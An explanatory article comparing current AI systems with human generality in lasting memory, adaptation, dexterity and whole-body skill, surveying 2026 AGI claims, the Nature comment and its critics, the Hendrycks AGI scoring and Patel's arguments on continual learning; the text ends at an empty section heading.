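# Do current AI systems match human generality? Memory, adaptation, dexterity and physical skill

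## What human generality means and what a current AI system is

Human generality is the capacity of one ordinary person to do a very wide range of mental and physical tasks, including tasks they have never met before. It is a standard for judging artificial intelligence (AI), especially general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and people use for many kinds of task. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These models answer questions, write software and solve research problems, but four human abilities are harder to find in them: lasting memory of events, quick adaptation to unfamiliar surroundings, skilled use of the hands, and command of a whole body across many physical jobs.

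The breadth of a system's abilities can vary independently of their level. As Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but does nothing else, while the first large language models (models that learn from text and produce text) were general but barely articulate. Early ideas of a generally intelligent machine included physical as well as mental breadth. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". To pass the later "coffee test", a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have since dropped the physical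 requirement.

### Four abilities in an ordinary day

A woman buttons her shirt while looking out of the window at the weather. At a station she has never used before, she has to select a zone on the ticket machine before her destination. She picks the wrong zone, goes back, and gets her ticket within a minute or two. At work her manager introduces a new colleague, Henrik, and that afternoon she greets him by name. In the evening she carries two bags of shopping up three flights of stairs, gets her keys out without putting both bags down, and cooks dinner.

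Greeting Henrik by name takes one-shot memory, a lasting memory formed from a single exposure. At the ticket machine she shows adaptation by working out the rules of an unfamiliar setting in a few attempts, without a teacher. Buttoning the shirt takes dexterity, the fine control of the fingers, guided here mostly by touch. The stairs, the keys and the cooking draw on broad physical skill, the ability of one body to do many different jobs in succession without being rebuilt or retrained in between.

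People do all of this imperfectly. She may forget Henrik's surname by the next morning, and the passenger behind her may need help with the machine. The fair comparison for an AI system is therefore how an ordinary adult usually performs, mistakes included. She also already knew that stations sell tickets and that machines have a way to cancel, so part of what looks like fast learning at the machine is applying what she knew before.

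### Kinds of human memory

Psychologists commonly separate working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory. Working memory holds a little information for a short time and lets a person manipulate it, as when the woman keeps the zone number in mind while she looks for the right key. Its structure is still disputed, according to *Working, declarative and procedural memory in specific language impairment*. Baddeley's model has a "central executive" that directs information into one temporary store for words and another for images and positions. A competing account describes attention focused on a few items from long-term memory.

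Episodic memory is the memory of particular events a person lived through. *Mathematical modeling of human memory* defines it as containing what happened, where and when, with recall that feels like reliving the episode. Semantic memory contains facts and concepts, such as the capital of a country or the meaning of a word, without the occasion on which the person learned them. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* groups both as declarative memory, which a person can recall consciously, and calls the experience of retrieving an episode "remembering".

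Meeting Henrik beside the elevator probably leaves both a memory of the episode and knowledge of a fact, that the new colleague's name is Henrik. The fact may outlast the memory of the episode. An AI system could likewise store the fact without keeping a record of the event, so a test of one kind of memory is a poor test of the other.

Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bike, driving a car or playing the piano. People build these skills over many trials and find them hard to put into words. Few could explain in useful detail how they do up a button. One-shot memory and practiced skill are therefore separate abilities in people, and a machine might have either without the other.

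Some of the evidence for these divisions comes from brain disease. *Memory and Self* reports that in most patients whose memory is affected, the disease mainly damages memory of their own past and spares the other systems. The fourfold scheme is a simplification, since the same review counts five long-term systems, adding one for perception and one for priming (the effect of earlier exposure on later responses, without awareness).

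### How a general-purpose model works

A language model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. In the main stage of training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this across an enormous body of text stores grammar, facts and problem-solving methods in the weights. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this "parametric memory" and describes the store of facts as a side effect of learning to predict text. The nearest human counterpart to parametric memory is semantic memory. Further training turns the network into an assistant and sharpens skills such as programming.

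After a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, however much people use it. GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives its knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, so on release day the weights lacked information about the previous four months. Customers cannot fill this gap by fine-tuning the model (training its weights further on new data), because OpenAI does not offer that option for it. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new experience after training without losing what it learned before, would need some way around the fixed weights.

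New information reaches the model through the context window, which is the text, images and other input that it can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, and the flagship Claude models' windows hold up to a million, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by Anthropic's estimate. The window contains the conversation so far and the answer in progress. A chat has continuity because the software sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn, and the model processes it afresh.

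The window also allows a kind of learning. If a user pastes in the rules of an invented card game and a few sample hands, the model may play the next hand well. This is in-context learning, in which the model does better because of what is in the window and its weights do not change. A new conversation without those rules starts from the same weights, so the model can no longer play the game.

Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context window to working memory. Both hold information for the current task, but human working memory holds only a little, while the window can hold text the length of several novels for as long as a session lasts. However, accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot".

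A harness is the software around the model that controls what the model sees, what the system keeps between steps and which tools are available. Anthropic says it processes inputs, manages tool calls and returns results. If a user asks for tomorrow's train times, for example, the harness puts the question and a list of tools into the context window. The model produces only text throughout this process. It writes a request for a web search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the window, and the model either writes an answer or requests another search.

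Harnesses also extend the system's memory. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness can have the model summarize it and replace the full history with the summary. This process, called compaction, can lose details. To retain information for longer, the system writes to and reads from external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases outside the weights. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the model writes a note. On Thursday, the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message, and the model can act on the preference even though its weights have not changed.

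The harness can determine whether a model succeeds at all. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even when the harness supplied extra tools, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished it from raw screenshots with a minimal harness. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to persistent files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as that of an older model, Opus 4.8. These are a developer's reports about its own product, but it is hard to dispute that a score reflects both the model and its harness, and that the same persistent files help some models more than others.

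### How a robot system differs

A robot adds sensors, such as cameras, and motors that move its joints. A control policy is the program that takes the latest sensor readings and a goal and outputs the next movement. It has to do this at short intervals, because a slipping cup can fall before a long chain of reasoning finishes. Control gets harder as a hand, arm or body gains degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move, because the policy has to coordinate all of them.

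Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and instructions and output robot movements. Google DeepMind pairs such a model with a reasoning model that plans. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the reasoning model observes the room, talks with people, works out the steps of a task and tracks progress, while the vision-language-action model turns each step into motor control. The vision-language-action model can control a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) calls the reasoning model a "high-level brain" that can delegate movement to any suitable action model.

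Version 2.5, which followed in November 2026, keeps this division of labor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents the two models as specialists that operate as one system. A chatbot that explains a recipe is therefore often a different model from the one that would move the pan. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* notes that the new version runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command.

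There are exceptions, and they have become more important in the last few months. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints by writing and running code. Each model had five practice episodes per task and kept only the files it had written. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. But Laurente-Ticong points out in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller, not the language model, kept the robot balanced.

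*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, reports that language models held the top two places on the company's index of robot control in late November, ahead of every dedicated robot model. But they were slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completed about one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens.

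### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about whether "AI" can do something often mix up what one model can do, what a company's systems can do together, and what someone could build with today's methods.

The GPT-6 Astra model accepts text and images and returns text. It does not handle audio or video. A user who asks the product for a photorealistic picture of a cat will still get one, because the model can call a separate tool that creates images.

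A company's systems together cover much more. When *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the new robot model, Google DeepMind also had separate models for images, audio, video, music and interactive worlds. The woman who learned Henrik's name is also the one who climbed the stairs, and she can use whatever she learns in one activity in the next. A collection of models can look as versatile as a person, but somebody has to build the connections between them. A note that a chat assistant saves about a fragile mug doesn't change how a robot grips the mug unless the robot's software reads the note.

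What people could build with today's methods is the hardest of these to settle, because nobody can test a system that does not exist. Results can change a lot without a new model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra model direct physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the median time was 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for another AI response between them. The model then succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell to 4 minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the change is large enough to show that a failure may come from the controls rather than the model. This does not justify crediting existing systems with what a better setup might one day achieve.

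### What current models do well

In late 2026 the strongest general-purpose models match or surpass human experts on many problems in mathematics, programming and science. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote in November that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". The blogger thezvi, who quotes the remark in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that the model solves extremely hard problems but finds that it has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Researchers say a system has a jagged profile when its abilities are far above the human level in some areas and far below it in others. In the simulated humanoid test, Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano but, like all the other models tested, failed to get any laundry into the washing machine.

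## The case that current models are already generally intelligent

People have uneven abilities too. A gifted mathematician may be a hopeless cook, and nobody doubts her general intelligence, so uneven abilities need not count against a machine either. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues defended this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. The four, who work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, concluded that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do, too".

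Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the models of the day had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI", a line Downes quotes. When Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) asked philosophers about the *Nature* comment, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answered that LLMs had been at that level for more than two years.

### What the argument asks of a general intelligence

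Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and refine it by looking at clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. Any exact line between the two would be arbitrary, since a child, an average adult and Einstein all have general intelligence, but to different degrees and with different strengths.

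These cases suggest two requirements, breadth and depth. In an account for the University of California, Johnson describes breadth as ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is strong performance within those domains.

The authors then reject requirements that they think critics have added without good reason. In their view, a general intelligence can make mistakes, because experts make them. It can lack some cognitive skills, because no person has them all. People cannot control eight arms independently, for example, as an octopus does. It does not have to work the way a human brain does. It also does not have to outdo people, which would make it a superintelligence.

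People infer that someone understands from her behavior, her conversation and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head, and Chen and colleagues want to apply the same rule to machines. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle one requires expert work such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judged that the best models of early 2026 had reached the lower two.

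Researchers have tested the lowest tier directly with a Turing test, in which judges hold a text conversation and decide whether the other party is human. Johnson reports that in a March 2025 study, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual people to be human.

The argument's strength is that it holds people and models to the same standard. If a stranger wrote competently about a dozen fields and won a medal at a mathematics olympiad, nobody would ask for further proof of general intelligence. Anyone who denies that a model with the same achievements is generally intelligent needs a reason that would not also rule out people.

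### Answers to objections

The "stochastic parrot" objection holds that a language model recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them, and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues answer that the models keep solving new problems. They call a theory that always predicts failure just beyond the latest success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Other critics say that the models know only words. Chen and colleagues reply that language compresses much of what people know about the world. A model can apply that knowledge outside language, for example by helping to design biology experiments.

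Other critics say current AI systems have no internal model of the physical world. The authors use an undemanding definition, under which a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system that can predict what happens to a glass dropped on carpet instead of stone would qualify. Ali Hasan, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objected that this ignores John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives correct Chinese answers by following a rulebook.

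The models also need far more data than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year, and that the child starts with the results of billions of years of evolution. Elisa Freschi, in the same comment thread, thinks the gap in data is too large for this answer to work and that infants recognize patterns in a way the models do not. Another weakness of the chess example is that it concerns how long a skill took to acquire, whereas a critic may want to know whether the player can still learn. A chess master who could never learn another opening would be at a serious disadvantage by the following season.

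Current models rarely act unless a user asks them to. The paper accepts this and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only those who came with questions. It also doesn't count models' false statements against their general intelligence, since people also have false memories and assert them with confidence. One commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge runs out, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

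### Whether behavior is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the inference from behavior to intelligence. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin argues that when people credit each other with intelligence, they also rely on knowing that the other person has a human brain and is not cheating. He compares this with buying fruit, where a quick look is enough in an ordinary shop but not if many people have spent years making convincing imitations. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, likewise separates what intelligence is from how to tell whether a system has it, and argues that the *Nature* comment begs the question.

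Maudlin's argument counts against the claim that good output proves intelligence, but it is less relevant to which human abilities a machine has. A system that could greet a new colleague by name a month after one meeting would have that ability in practice, whatever went on inside it.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus present evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the input indicated the uncertainty. This difference is real, but the researchers found it by observing behavior, so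 it is a stronger objection to coarse tests than to judging machines by what they do.

The same three authors say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, a higher standard than high benchmark scores. They also play down the models' mathematical results as quick recombination of existing techniques, sometimes on problems that had stayed open because few people had looked at them. Later events have undermined this second argument. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated, computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

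A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that comparing the models with people is unfair, because the models have access to far more data, memory and energy than any person, so equal results do not show equal ability. The commenter likens the argument for general intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that "we achieved flight". But the projectile does travel through the air, so the analogy gives good reason to doubt that the models work efficiently and weaker reason to doubt what they achieve.

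### The argument from disability

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. This did not diminish his intelligence. They add that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio.

The same reasoning applies to memory. *They die every day*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes Gwern Branwen calling language models "truly amnesiac". On Daily Nous, David Duffy compares them to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that severely impairs memory for new events. He does not think such a deficit rules out general intelligence.

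If a person can lose an ability and remain intelligent, that ability is not necessary for intelligence, and a machine without it may also be intelligent. Anyone who claims that a machine without hands or lasting memory cannot be intelligent would have to say the same of people who lack them.

Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, supported this argument on physical skill but not on memory and adaptation. They proposed a model of AGI with human-level cognition but without human-level senses or dexterity, and called it the "Helen-Hawking model" after the deafblind author Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking. A screen, keyboard and mouse might give such a system enough contact with the world. However, they considered real-time learning and long-term memory essential. They thought it extremely unlikely that language models would become AGI with minor enhancements, partly because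 the models got almost all their knowledge from training beforehand.

It also matters whether someone lost an ability or never had it. Hawking was diagnosed with motor neuron disease at 21, after a childhood of walking and handling things. Adults who develop amnesia usually keep many older memories and much of what they learned from those experiences. Such cases show that a mind can continue without an ability, but not whether it could have developed without one. Keller is a better test because she lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. But she learned language by touch, from words her teacher spelled into her hand, so her case is evidence about eyes and ears, not hands.

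A closer parallel comes from developmental amnesia. In 1997 the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered early damage, in one case at birth, to the hippocampus, a part of the brain crucial for remembering events. All three had great trouble remembering the day's events, yet they attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and acquired a roughly normal knowledge of facts. A person can therefore grow up intelligent with very poor episodic memory. But these three kept learning facts year after year, which a model with fixed weights does not do, so calling the models amnesiac understates the difference in that respect.

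A model may learn from text much of what a child learns from experience. Its expert answers are good evidence that it can do this for many kinds of knowledge. The argument from disability cannot show how much a model can learn this way, because no human has ever learned from text instead of experience.

The argument also removes requirements for intelligence one at a time, whereas current models lack several human abilities at once. One person can be intelligent without dexterity and another without lasting memory, but it does not follow that a mind that never had either can be intelligent.

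An ability can be part of human generality even if intelligence doesn't require it. Will Conner, on Daily Nous, objects that the *Nature* comment switches between "intelligence" and "general intelligence" when it discusses aliens and brains in vats. *Turing cycles* (2026) identifies another slip, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Daniel Story points out that the *Nature* comment defines AGI by the cognitive tasks people can do. If motor control is among those tasks, the alien who communicates by radio is intelligent but falls short of AGI.

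Memory poses a greater difficulty, because remembering a colleague's name is a cognitive task by any definition. It also matters in practice. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* observes that people who cannot form new memories are "not highly employable for knowledge work". Such a person might be brilliant in conversation but still need help to continue a project from one day to the next.

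### Why "Levels of AGI" left out physical tasks

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, took a middle position. It rated systems separately for breadth and for performance. A system at the "competent" level, for instance, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. The scheme covers only non-physical tasks. *Levels of AGI* noted that most definitions of AGI already had this limit and that the physical abilities of AI systems seemed to lag behind their other abilities.

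According to *Levels of AGI*, physical skill makes a system more general, but a system can count as AGI without it. The paper allows that a body might be necessary for acquiring some kinds of knowledge. It treats the ability to learn new tasks, however, as a prerequisite for generality. It therefore gives a reason for leaving dexterity out of the definition of AGI, but not for leaving out learning. The lag in robotics is a weak reason for leaving out dexterity, since it shows only that physical tasks are hard for machines.

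### The claims of 2026

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim more bluntly in a March conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Fortune, 2026). Fridman's proposed test was whether AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang said, adding that the company would not have to keep its value forever. In July the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson made his claim about problems that a person can solve on paper, which excludes manual skills.

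When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he agreed that the meaning of AGI was unsettled and praised Alan Turing for replacing an undefined word with a test. On September 6, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

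Neither man named a test that Astra had passed, and AGI Society found no definition in either statement. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that Brockman relied on OpenAI's own definition, systems generally smarter than humans, and that Huang gave none. Huang also had a financial interest, because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. This does not make him wrong, but a declaration without a test adds no evidence. Gary Marcus, who had replied to the *Nature* comment with two co-authors, called the declaration an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

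### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

On September 10, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found strong scores in some areas and moderate ones in others. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of adaptation, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

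The comparison also had gaps. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. It noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Its survey of proposals includes the coffee test, which Astra could take only through a robot. The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra put it into a form a computer could check.

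The most specific of the proposals comes from a bet that Marcus made with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about where AI would stand at the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries
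- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, again with little or no help
- make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no help
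- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus said in September that Astra met only one or two of his criteria, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this objection, because a system that fails the three prize-level tasks can score at most seven and so misses the mark, as almost every human would. But the list is also narrower than an ordinary person's abilities. The video game is the only task that directly measures quick adaptation to an unfamiliar setting. No task requires hands, and a system could pass the film test without remembering a month later having seen the film.

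## The case that memory and learning are still missing

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, proposes a set of tests of general intelligence, one of which is remembering a film two days after watching it. Marcus, whose bet was only about whether a system could follow the film, is a co-author. Like Chen and colleagues, Hendrycks and his co-authors want an AGI to match people in both breadth and depth, but they reach a different verdict because they count the ability to keep learning and retaining new information as part of breadth. On this view, a system that cannot keep learning is not general, however much it knows. Its knowledge dates from its training, which cannot include facts that arise later, such as the names of new colleagues or the rules of a new office.

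### What "A Definition of AGI" measures

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a single well-educated adult's. It need not match the combined expertise of all such adults. They measure mental abilities rather than economic value, and deliberately leave out movement and touch.

They chose the abilities on the list using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who can repeat long strings of digits are usually also good at reciting them backwards, and this link is much stronger than the link between either test and vocabulary, then both digit tests probably draw on a shared ability. About a century of such studies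 has produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and many narrow abilities, such as associative memory, at the bottom. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow this scheme, explicitly or not.

"A Definition of AGI" derives ten domains from the theory's broad abilities and gives each one 10% of a total score, with 100% meaning AGI. It grades two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

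| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognizing letters to composing clear text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what others think | 0 | 7 |
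| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing stored knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
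| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a total score for any model released in 2026.

### What the memory tests ask for

In every test of long-term storage, the evaluator presents some material and then opens a new session before asking about it, so the material is no longer in the context window. The evaluator also switches off external tools such as internet search. In most of the examples, the system has 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences before the questions.

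Four of the ten points are for associative memory, the ability to link previously unrelated things. In one task, the system is shown several faces with full names and must later name a face or say that it is new. The woman did much the same when she greeted Henrik, though after a shorter delay. Other tasks require the system to keep following a user's preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, without a reminder, or to encrypt a message with an invented cipher when given only the cipher's name.

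Meaningful memory, worth three points, is memory for the gist. The system has to answer questions about the plot and characters of a 3,000-word story or a film, or say whether a user mentioned one topic before or after another. The last three points are for verbatim memory, which is exact recall of material such as a phone number, a limerick, a circuit diagram or a list of 10 to 20 words.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three kinds. Full marks for storage would have raised GPT-5's total from 57% to 67%. It lost the remaining 33 points in seven other domains.

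By this sum, storage was the largest single gap but made up less than a quarter of the shortfall. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it more serious than that. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power however good the other parts are. A system that scored 90% in total but zero for storage would still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

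The low weight of adaptation, the ability the woman used at the ticket machine, is harder to defend. Adaptation counts for one point in a hundred, so a system could fail the test for it and still score 99%. The test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice was right, and has to find a new rule when the old one stops working without warning. GPT-5 did not earn the point.

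Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought storage would need a breakthrough, probably no larger than the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Henning's *Continual Learning* (2025) reaches a more skeptical conclusion from the same scores. With both storage scores at zero, there is no trend to extend, so Henning considers any confident date for AGI an illusion. But a forecaster can also use other evidence, such as how long comparable problems took to solve.

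### Why remembering is not the same as learning

Khoja and Hiscott treat long-term storage and continual learning as the same thing, but Henning separates them. A system with a good external memory could write down facts and look them up, but continual learning also requires it to improve from what it has stored. Henning's example of missing storage is a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A perfect watering log would fix that problem, but the robot might still never learn that the fern above the radiator dries out sooner than the other plants.

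*A Definition of AGI* gives eight of its ten memory points for recalling material and the other two for following preferences or procedures that someone has taught the system. None of the points depends on whether the system does a job better in its fourth week than in its first.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, made this kind of improvement the core of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks. He argued that skill alone proves little, because developers can buy it, either by building knowledge into a program or by giving it unlimited practice. In simplified form, his measure is an average over many tasks of

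generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much the situations in the final test differ from those the system has prepared for. Prior knowledge is what the system had at the start, and experience is what it took in while learning the task. If two players with the same background reach the same standard in a new card game, one after 5 hands and the other after 50,000, the first is much more intelligent by this measure. Chollet defined these quantities using information theory, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system.

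By this measure, Chen and colleagues' two chess masters are equally skilled but not equally intelligent, because one learned ten times faster. Their point about the head start that evolution gives a child fits the formula better, because whatever evolution supplies counts as prior knowledge and lowers the child's score. No one knows by how much, so the formula cannot settle the comparison between a child and a model.

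The difference in the amount of text is easier to estimate. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion has processed 100,000 times as much text as the person. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, so it exaggerates the gap in total experience. But Patel finds a similar gap in the amount of practice at particular tasks. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

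### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast on AI, described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks. A new human assistant might start at the same level or lower, but she would learn from corrections and her own mistakes, and within a few months would know what Patel wanted. The models did not improve this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect it to be solved within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him.

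In late 2025, AI companies were training models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this effort would make little sense if a system that learned like a person were close, because such a system could learn Excel on the job.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) begins with the companies' argument. As Patel presents it, training may use data inefficiently, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The important measure is how fast the model learns within a session, which is improving. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. With a large enough context window, a model might hold all six months of that experience and never need new weights.

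Patel has two main replies. First, this kind of training works best on tasks that a model can easily repeat. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task at once, each with its own copy of the software, but they cannot all fight the same election, argue the same court case or build the same business. Results in these fields may take years, and nobody can replay events to find out which decision mattered. A learner therefore has to learn a lot from a few examples.

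Second, a model loses whatever it learns in a session unless that learning is added to its weights. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He doubts that ever-longer contexts can replace updating the weights. People compress what they experience, and he thinks this helps them apply it to new cases.

The first reply is stronger, because the usual training method lacks material for one kind of work and a better memory would not supply that material. The second holds only if lessons have to go into the weights, but a system could also keep them as notes. Experiments can test whether notes can pass on skills in addition to facts.

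Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), goes further than Patel. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, though this is a judgment and not a measurement. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent has to keep updating its picture of the world. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when new training changes the weights, "totally curable". He and Javed have a stake in these claims because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

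### What Patel changed his mind about in 2026

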